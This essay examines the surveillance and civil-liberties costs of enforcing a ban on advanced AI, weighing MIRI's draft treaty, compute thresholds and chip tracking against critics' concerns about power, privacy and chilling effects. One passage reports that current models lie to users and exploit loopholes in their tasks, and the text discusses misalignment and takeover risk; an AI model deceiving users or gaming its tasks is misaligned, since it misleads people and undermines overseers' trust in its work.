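# Surveillance and civil-liberties costs of enforcing a ban on advanced AI

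## What enforcing a ban on advanced AI would require

A ban on advanced AI would outlaw developing artificial intelligence beyond a set level of capability or training scale, under national or international law. Most supporters of a ban want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at intellectual work and that, they fear, nobody could control. No such ban is in force. To enforce one, governments would have to know who owns powerful AI chips, who rents them and what they are used to compute. This would require monitoring many people and firms that have no interest in building a superintelligence.

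The most detailed public text of a ban is a model treaty of fifteen articles drafted by four staff members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, potentially for decades. No government has adopted the treaty, and its drafters acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

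At the national level, a ban has been proposed but not enacted. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, which would outlaw superintelligence permanently, pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. According to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that President Trump had repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI that same week.

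### Why bans target computing power

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. In training, computers adjust those numbers, often for weeks or months, until the model performs well on huge quantities of data. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Both use compute, the processing power of chips, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together on one job. The draft agreement mainly restricts training.

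Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, such as multiplications. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, performs about 990 trillion of them a second, so a single H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 (a one followed by 24 zeros). The largest training runs probably passed 100 times that amount, or 10^26 FLOP, in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a digest of an international scientific assessment.

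Counting operations is an indirect way to limit what AI can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. The American bill uses both approaches. Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by its abilities and includes any system that people could easily modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The temporary pause instead applies at 10^25 operations or more, Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

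Compute also appeals to an enforcer because it requires hardware. Anyone can copy software in moments and hide it on a memory stick, whereas AI chips are expensive, specialized and hard to make, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the great majority. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips that go into them, using lithography machines that only ASML produces. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory these chips need. China's emerging chip industry makes tracking harder, but Scher and colleagues still think it feasible to follow nearly every new AI chip from the factory onwards. Large data centers are also hard to hide because of their size and electricity use.

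### The rules of the draft agreement

The draft agreement sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free of reporting and approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

AI companies already train models well above the upper limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times that amount. The draft agreement would let people keep using such models. Many are freely available for download and nobody can recall them, so the agreement restricts large-scale retraining instead. The bill's pause would apply at a threshold ten times higher than the draft agreement's ban.

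In the middle band, a government would report each run in advance to an international technical body and give that body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

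Authorities cannot enforce a ban without knowing where the chips are. The draft agreement defines a covered cluster as any linked set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find all its covered clusters, bring them into declared and monitored facilities, and submit a register with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to ship their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely.

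Few individuals own that much hardware, but the category includes more than AI companies. Three servers in the same building with eight H100s each would count, as would every supercomputer, whatever it is used for. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

Limits on hardware alone would not be enough for long. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year, so a training run of a size that is harmless today could be dangerous later. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research into more powerful or more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across machines in different places, and better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing any research that the technical body classes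 as banned. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

An executive council would oversee the technical body. Its first members would be the United States and China, which would act by consensus and could each veto the technical body's decisions. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change could stand for thirty days before the council had to agree to it.

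The technical body would also have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments for verification efforts that build on their intelligence services. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft with the same thresholds, would instead create a fifteen-member council and a new international agency, and the agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. For a company or hospital whose files the inspectors had seen, who receives the information may matter more than the exact FLOP threshold.

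### What the authorities would watch, and whose data they would collect

Enforcement on these lines involves watching five things: chips, cloud customers, workloads, sites and people.

Records would track each chip from manufacture through sale and installation to certified destruction. Most of this data would describe machines and the firms that make, sell and operate them. Some would identify smaller buyers, because under the draft agreement governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case someone builds a hidden cluster from loose chips. Investigators could also examine distributors' financial records and interview the technicians who build data centers.

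A chip register does not show who is using a chip, because many organizations rent compute over the internet from cloud providers, sometimes using hardware in another country. Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of barring customers outside the coalition from renting. To do this, providers would have to establish who their customers are. The data involved would include cloud users' names, company ownership, payment details, and metadata such as when and how much they used the service.

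Workload monitoring goes further by examining what a chip is computing, to distinguish permitted uses from prohibited training. The methods range from measuring a facility's power consumption to rerunning an operator's declared computations and checking that the results match. The more intrusive methods could expose cloud users' files and programs. They could also expose people who have never rented a chip, because a training dataset may contain their names, health records or banking data. These people would have no say in the inspection and might never learn of it. The draft agreement would give inspectors access to the training data of every monitored run, with access logs and protections against copying.

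Sites subject to inspection would include declared data centers, chip factories and any place where another government suspects hidden activity. Inspectors at a suspected site could record its staff, visitors and vehicles along with its hardware.

Enforcement would also involve monitoring people, mainly researchers. Officials could interview those who used to work on restricted topics or now work in related fields, track their employment, and place auditors inside selected organizations. Whistleblowers would supply information too, some of it about their colleagues.

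### The liberties at stake

Four separate interests are involved, and a safeguard for one may do nothing for another.

Privacy concerns what others learn and keep about a person. A cloud provider that keeps customer logs for years can harm it even if no official enters a building. Encryption and strict access rules can limit the harm, at least in principle.

Freedom from unreasonable search limits when the state may enter premises or examine someone's papers and files. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects this freedom, and police ordinarily need a reason to suspect a particular person or place. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would monitor every covered cluster continuously, even with no reason to suspect its operator. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents: the government inspectors stationed at American nuclear power plants, and the meat inspectors whom slaughterhouses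 must have in order to operate. Those inspectors do not work among large stores of other people's private files, so the precedents support inspecting the machines more than inspecting the data.

The research restrictions would affect free speech and inquiry, because a person who owns no chips could break them by giving a lecture or publishing a paper. The closest American precedent is a 1946 rule that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Courts have never definitively ruled on whether that rule is constitutional.

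A ban would also restrict owners' control of their property. They would keep legal title to their chips but could not move them without two weeks' notice and approval, or scrap them without supervision. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could rely on its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes if it compensates the owners. Compensation would address much of the owners' objection, but it is a poor remedy for people whose medical records are leaked or researchers who are barred from publishing a paper.

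### The nearest existing machinery

The closest existing system to this is chip export control. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license to send advanced AI chips to certain countries, and in November 2026 it extended the controls to remote use. BIS (2026) says the extension is meant to stop customers from getting around the limits through data centers in third countries. The central change, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that chips now need a license if they serve data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

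Enforcing such a rule requires knowing where chips are and who rents them, so two of the five kinds of monitoring already partly exist. A ban would add routine checks on what the chips compute, both for a country's own companies and universities and for foreign customers.

Scher and colleagues concede that some elements of their plan, such as tracking researchers, could enable authoritarian abuse, and much of the argument over a ban is about how much weight to give that danger. Some people would accept the surveillance, with safeguards, because they think uncontrolled AI is a greater threat to life and freedom. Others would refuse it because they expect such powers to expand beyond their original purpose, whatever limits the law sets at the start. A third group would replace as much of the surveillance as possible with technical proofs, which would let an operator show that its chips had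 been used within the rules while revealing little else about what they had done.

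## The case for accepting the surveillance

Scher and colleagues do not want surveillance for its own sake. They regard it as the price of a ban that works, and their argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligence that does not share human goals could kill everyone.
2. A single developer, anywhere in the world, would be enough to build one.
3. Rival governments will not stop their own work unless they can check that the others have stopped.
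4. Checking means observing chips, data centers and researchers.
5. Some surveillance is therefore acceptable.

The fear of extinction comes from the way companies build AI. Engineers train a model rather than writing its behavior line by line, and nobody can reliably predict from the numbers inside a trained model what it will do in an unfamiliar situation, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point to current models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts, and expect harder problems in more capable systems, at a stage when people could no longer recover from a mistake. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not step in.

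Scher and colleagues base their argument on only a 10 percent chance of extinction, a figure they say many experts accept. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They add that governments already regulate nuclear power strictly to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

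Scher and colleagues think that a ban on superintelligence, unlike most arms control, could not survive a single exception. MIRI wrote in *New Report*, which announced the draft agreement, "Dangerous AI development by anyone anywhere threatens everyone everywhere." The Non-Proliferation Treaty has held down the number of nuclear-armed states even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrict other countries, the next developer might need a couple of years.

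A ban would need checks because governments would not trust each other to comply. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher compared the problem to the Soviet-American treaties on nuclear missiles and said of other countries' promises, "I don't just want to take them at their word." If governments relied on owners to report their chips, each side would assume the other was hiding some. Remote checks would not yet solve this, because the technology is immature and an owner could decline to install the necessary software. Inspectors would therefore first have to find the hardware.

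The argument depends mostly on the claim about extinction. The reasoning about rivals and verification is standard in arms control, and without the threat of extinction it would justify only the usual kind of treaty, in which governments tolerate some cheating. If one violator is enough to cause extinction, monitoring must be far more thorough. An inspectorate that found 95 percent of hidden clusters would be a success in most fields but might still fail here. The conclusion is modest because "some surveillance" leaves open which kinds and how much, so a person could accept every step and still oppose tracking researchers.

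Supporters also have a civil-liberties reason to act early. Inspectors can check limits on training at a relatively small number of large facilities. Once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments would have to control its use as well, and Scher and colleagues warn that this would take "more invasive measures." Inspectors might then need to know what people were asking an AI to do. The drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously call for this. Models have become much more capable since then, so it may already be harder to argue that limits on training are enough.

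### How many people own the hardware

The drafters' main reassurance is that few people own anything the inspectors would want to see. They set the threshold for a covered cluster at 16 H100-equivalents partly so that ordinary people could not break the rules by accident. According to MIRI, one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the threshold equals about 50 to 160 home computers. Scher and colleagues say nobody would cross it with a few old gaming consoles. Even a hobbyist with 16 H100s would have to run them for about a week to reach the size of training run that requires a report.

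The people and firms that do own such hardware would be closely inspected, but the drafters argue that such inspection is nothing new. They cite the inspectors at American nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons and collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

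The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), makes a similar case for a different proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would let AI advance slowly under limits agreed between the United States and China. Chip factories, large buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections, and either country could eventually halt the chips remotely. Alexander compares this to the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which also require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Those rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but few people would say they have created a police state.

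Alexander acknowledges some real losses of freedom, though none involves searching a private computer. The chip industry, now about as regulated as the average American industry, would become one of the most heavily regulated. Governments might have to tax consumer devices temporarily, and companies could no longer train new models for anyone to download.

The comparison with medicines is less reassuring than it seems, because rules for factories can produce records about individuals. Pharmacies, for example, must enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that doctors across the state can consult. The defense of Plan A also doesn't cover everything in the draft agreement. Plan A would make AI companies publish their research methods, while the draft agreement would prohibit much of that research.

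### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technology, that restricting research is "normally a bad idea," and that verification might leak sensitive information. They also warn of authoritarianism, naming three parts of their plan that a government could abuse: gathering AI hardware into fewer places, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. They accept this danger because they think an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more.

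They offer three safeguards for cases in which the agreement would expand a government's power at home: multilateral control, narrowly defined authority, and transparency. All three appear in a single sentence, without detail. MIRI promised to consider the threat of authoritarianism in later posts. For now, the draft agreement is the best guide to how the safeguards might work.

Multilateral control is the best developed of them. The American and Chinese vetoes protect each government from the other, but they do much less for someone whose own government misuses what it learns.

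Several clauses limit what inspectors may do. They could not take data or storage devices out of a training facility. A researcher's home government could sit in on interviews to prevent misconduct, and reports on researchers would have to keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Facilities that matter to national security, meaning military and intelligence data centers, could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Hospitals and law firms, which also hold confidential information, would have to rely on a more general intention, stated in a footnote, to keep verification methods secure and narrow "when possible."

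Transparency is the weakest of the three. To protect the privacy of individuals and governments, Scher and colleagues suggest adopting intelligence agencies' rule that nobody may pass on shared information without the consent of the agency that supplied it. They note that this can keep information even from oversight bodies. The rule would keep a researcher's file from spreading, but it could also stop a court or a parliamentary committee from finding out how officials had used the file.

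Other advocates of a halt approach these costs differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* begins with the libertarian point that all law ultimately rests on force, then argues that two kinds of violence differ in an important way. The treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, limits inspections of suspected sites to 20 a year in each country, unless the council votes to change the number. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with the inspected state's sensitive information, but the clause does not mention individuals. *If Anyone Builds It* would also have officials monitor the "whereabouts" of certain researchers, while the draft agreement mentions only their employment.

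The campaign group ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence itself. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on building new data centers in the United States because it would still leave room for someone to build a dangerous AI. Prohibiting superintelligence instead would spare many lawful businesses, but if the five-step argument is right, somebody would still have to check what the data centers were doing.

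### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much broader argument for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies and gray ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

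Bostrom's main illustration is a world of "easy nukes." A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If governments banned nuclear physics, physicists would guess the reason and some would talk. People would also hide glass and batteries from attempts to confiscate them. Among millions of people, a few would destroy a city out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, and the authorities enforce the prohibitions with paid informants, raids on homes and constant digital monitoring.

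Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He argues that two changes would protect against most such technologies: global governance strong enough to settle the most dangerous disputes between states, and preventive policing that lets a state reliably stop any individual or small group from committing a seriously illegal act.

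Bostrom imagines an extreme form of such policing, the "High-tech Panopticon." Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output. It would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. A government might therefore want the system ready in advance, even if most of it stayed switched off.

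Bostrom does not recommend building the system. He gives the tag a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag," and warns that even an idle system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism," because a later government could switch it on. Such a system might protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and the need for protection as one reason for stronger surveillance that other reasons may outweigh. Critics have sometimes missed this. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* described the plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote, and its author later accepted a reader's correction.

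The Panopticon is also poorly suited to the risks of superintelligence. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a race to build superintelligence as a problem of incentives among powerful actors, in which a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a more reckless rival. For problems of this kind, he writes, "it is less clear how domestic surveillance could help." Surveillance might make treaties easier to verify, but it could just as easily worsen conflict between states. Bostrom's analysis therefore supports an agreement between governments more than surveillance of their citizens.

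*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is a fair point against watching everyone to find would-be mass murderers, but it does little to answer the fear of superintelligence, because a company could cause the disaster while trying to make a useful product. The essay also questions whether dangerous technology must keep advancing. Supporters of a ban could agree, since they propose stopping one line of technology. Bostrom also thinks it can make sense to give up particularly dangerous lines of research, though not technological progress as a whole. An essay in *Nautilus* shares the worry that states are losing the power to protect people from distant attackers, but still finds the Panopticon dystopian.

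In the world of easy nukes, the Panopticon would have to cover everyone because everyone has the ingredients. The draft agreement can leave most people alone because AI chips are scarce, more like enriched uranium than like glass. That exemption would end if better methods made dangerous training possible on home computers, because the claim that one violator is enough to cause disaster would then apply to every household.

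Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so." They propose instead to stop the research that would make home computers dangerous. Their plan protects the privacy of ordinary computer owners partly by limiting what researchers may study, teach and publish.

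## The case against building the enforcement machinery

A person can take the danger of superintelligence seriously and still oppose building the system that would enforce a ban on it. Critics of a ban mostly argue about what governments would have to build, how long it would keep working and who would end up controlling it. These arguments don't depend on one another, and some apply more strongly to the draft agreement than others.

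### A computer that runs every program but one

The oldest of these arguments predates modern AI. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' conference, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argued that lawmakers who regulate most technologies well make mistakes with computers because computers are general-purpose. Lawmakers can usually remove a feature from a specialized machine, since a car without a hands-free phone is still a car. But a computer is more like a wheel, and they can't order a wheel that works for everybody except bank robbers.

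A general-purpose computer can run any program, and engineers do not know how to build one that runs every program except a forbidden one. They can instead build an ordinary computer with hidden software that monitors what the owner runs and blocks whatever the authorities dislike. Sony used this method to protect its music. Six million of its CDs secretly installed software that monitored the computer for attempts to read the songs and hid itself from the owner.

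Doctorow also described how such controls grow. A film company encrypts a film, then has to stop viewers from saving the decrypted copy, then from finding the key, then from telling other people how to find it. Protecting the file eventually led to laws restricting what people may say. The draft agreement similarly extends from controls on chips to controls on lectures about training methods.

He granted that some programs would frighten even him, and predicted that industries far more powerful than Hollywood would ask for the same controls. One of his examples was 3D printing. In June 2026 the California State Assembly approved a bill to require surveillance software for 3D printers, according to *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (Mir and Braun, 2026), an appeal from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

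Supporters of a ban can answer that copying a song takes one cheap computer and a few seconds, while training a leading model takes hardware that hardly anyone owns. An inspector can count chips without reading anything stored on them. This is a good answer for home computers, because a rule that starts at 16 H100s requires no spyware on laptops.

It also mostly works for checks on where chips are. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends an American bill that would make companies verify that advanced chips stay in authorized places. The fund, an advocacy group, says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* a feature such as a kill switch, so a manufacturer would still be free to add one.

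Inside a covered cluster, though, Doctorow's argument holds. The same chips can simulate the weather or train a prohibited model, so to rule out prohibited training, an inspector has to be able to tell the two apart. Every job on the machine is therefore subject to inspection, including the great majority that have nothing to do with AI.

### Who would hold the power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, is more concerned with who would be left in control of the technology. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, "concentrating power in unsustainable ways" and perhaps undoing some of what societies gained from the Enlightenment. He wanted openness and broad consultation instead, so that society could defend itself. Earlier that year, Lazar, Howard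 and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued from the history of technology that the people who control a technology tend to be a greater danger than the technology itself.

A licensing system would let a few approved firms work with the most capable models while everyone else used whatever those firms chose to sell. It would also limit who could check their work, because only their own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

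It is harder to accuse a total ban of favoring the leading companies, because nobody would get a license for the largest training runs and so no company could pull further ahead by building a larger model. But the leading companies could keep running their existing models, while a newcomer could not lawfully train a rival. Unless governments added rules about access, the ban would favor whichever companies were leading when it took effect.

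The enforcers would gain power too. A government that can order a company to switch off its chips has great power over that company, whatever the original purpose of the order. Critics can already point to the Pentagon's actions against the AI company Anthropic. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), by two EFF staff members, cites those actions and calls the Trump administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

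The drafters reply that an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more. That is plausible for companies, since one of them might own a superintelligence if there were no agreement. It is less reassuring about governments, because the agreement would give the two strongest ones new authority over computing in order to end the race.

### Growing intrusion for a shrinking benefit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case against restriction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use the nuclear term "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as chip export controls, licenses or prohibitions on freely downloadable models. They point out that many organizations have published their code, data and training methods, and that both hardware and algorithms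 keep getting cheaper. Watching large data centers works only while training requires them. Once it doesn't, governments would have to accept failure or adopt "increasingly draconian measures."

They also think such policies make society fragile. If many applications depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. A government that relies on keeping a technology scarce may also be unprepared when somebody leaks or steals a model.

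Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. Resilience against cyberattacks means paying people who report software flaws and giving hospitals, schools and power grids AI tools to find flaws in their own software. Resilience against biological weapons means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not AI causes the attack, and few of them require anyone to inspect a data center.

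They also argue from legitimacy. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count belief in catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, as one of these. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has a comparable record for AI takeover, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. This objection applies directly to Scher and colleagues, whose case rests on a 10 percent chance of extinction. A supporter of a ban can reply that an unverifiable estimate might just as easily be too low. The principle also creates a problem for AI companies, since people who reasonably fear superintelligence never agreed to let anyone build it.

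The two returned to the subject in 2026 to answer the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) had questioned whether AI is normal and suggested that its dangers might justify "extraordinary" regulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* gives three marks of an extraordinary measure: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not doing the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. An enforced ban would have the first two by design. It could avoid the third if legislatures passed it, although the draft agreement's emergency power to change thresholds for thirty days comes close to bypassing them.

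Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of restriction to say where they would stop, and whether they would ban downloadable models or restrict the movement of researchers between countries. Governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, but each new digital technology with dangerous uses could prompt another round of controls. A response to one risk could then become a permanent power over what citizens may build and publish. Kapoor and Narayanan cite historical examples on both sides. The United States eventually dropped most of its restrictions on encryption software, which now protects online banking. But after a wave of dynamite attacks by terrorists, Americans accepted a larger surveillance apparatus, which remained in place.

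The draft agreement withstands this challenge better than vaguer proposals do because it sets numerical thresholds, leaves existing models alone, and includes an explicit statement that it would restrict research. The 2026 essay's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium can also be disputed, since the handful of companies that make advanced chips look like such a bottleneck for at least the next several years.

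But it might not last. If algorithms keep cutting the necessary computation to a third each year, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need less than 10^22 in a little over four years, too little to trigger even the reporting requirement. The draft agreement limits research to prevent this, which more or less confirms the critics' point that the controls cannot stay confined to hardware.

Resilience is a weaker answer to superintelligence than to criminals and terrorists, because patching hospital software does little against a system that can outthink everyone defending it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, saying that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence and that releasing models openly might make one harder to control. They recommend cautious openness for now and readiness to change course. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects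 that a technology isn't necessarily normal just because its effects are gradual at first, though its author suspects that some of their policies may be right anyway.

By November 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still call resilience the most neglected defense, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They concede that restricting access might help in the short run and that the US government has a poor record on resilience. That record weakens their alternative, but it also counts against a worldwide inspectorate, which would demand much more of the same officials.

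### Distrust of a global authority

Other critics object to the plan because it is international. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wrote in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that worldwide controls on AI would be unworkable and dangerous in themselves. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret program to make them. Thierer prefers looser cooperation among governments, companies and professional bodies.

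Scher and colleagues would say that this is why they want inspections, which the 1972 convention lacked. Their argument about cheating is better than Thierer's. Thierer's worry about coercion is harder to dismiss, because the draft agreement would make the Chinese government a joint supervisor and send it everything the inspectors learned.

### What civil-liberties groups have said

Digital-rights groups have so far focused more on other uses of AI and have not led the opposition. EFF does not appear to have published a position on chip tracking or compute monitoring. When California's governor issued an executive order on AI in September 2026, the *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026) welcomed the debate but said that the most immediate concerns were not "sci-fi scenarios" about superintelligence, and pointed instead to biased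 algorithms that companies already use in employment decisions.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* names Nvidia, the Chinese government and industry associations as the opponents of chip tracking. All of them have commercial or strategic reasons to object. But AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that critics also invoke the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan for access to encrypted messages. Advocates answer that ordinary phones can already report where they are.

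The closest thing to a civil-liberties verdict on compute monitoring is a response to a January 2024 proposal by the US Commerce Department. The proposal would have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who used the service to train certain large AI models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington group that works on privacy and free expression, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers. But CDT (2024) said the reporting duty would break a federal privacy law that requires officials to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before demanding such records. It also thought the proposal defined the models so loosely that it might cover almost any large model.

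The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warned that the proposed rule would create large stores of personal data, which governments could demand and hackers could steal. The comment did not discuss a ban on advanced AI. Supporters of a ban could meet legal objections by passing a new statute that requires a court order, but the data would still be stored.

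### The harm of being watched

Even if inspectors never leak a file, prosecute an innocent person or use a record for anything except the ban, people may still change their behavior because they know they could be watched. They may avoid a lawful topic or choose a duller project because they can't tell how an official will later interpret it. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to detect because it consists of things people didn't read, write or study.

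The best-known attempt to measure it is *Chilling Effects* (2016) by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden that revealed mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney chose 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He compared the articles' monthly readership before and after the disclosures, over a total of 32 months.

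Readership had been rising and was about 3 million views a month just before the news broke. Within two months it had fallen by more than a quarter, to about 2.2 million, and the upward trend did not resume. Views of a comparison group of articles about American security agencies fell much less. Reading these pages was legal, and almost none of the readers could have been of interest to the NSA.

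Penney's study is limited because he had only readership totals, with no record of who the readers were or why they stayed away. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have made readership unusually high in the months before the disclosures. Finally, he measured a reaction to publicity about surveillance rather than to surveillance itself, since the NSA had been collecting data for years while readership grew.

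Other researchers have found similar effects by different methods. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, found that after June 2013 people made fewer Google searches for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. In a 2016 experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, reminders of surveillance made some people less willing to post an opinion that they thought most others rejected. The effect appeared mainly among those who considered the surveillance justified, so having a good reason for surveillance may not prevent the harm. In a survey of more than 1,200 American adults that Penney published in 2017, a majority said they would be less likely to discuss certain topics online if they knew the government was monitoring them. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers may exaggerate how much people would actually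 change their behavior.

None of these studies involved inspections of data centers. The drafters can fairly argue that almost everyone reads encyclopedias, whereas few people train models on 16 H100s. Someone with a laptop would have little reason to feel watched, but a graduate student using a university cluster might. Because the boundary of restricted research would be uncertain and could change overnight, researchers would be safest staying well away from it, and some lawful work on making AI cheaper or safer would probably never begin.

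## How small a computer would have to be monitored

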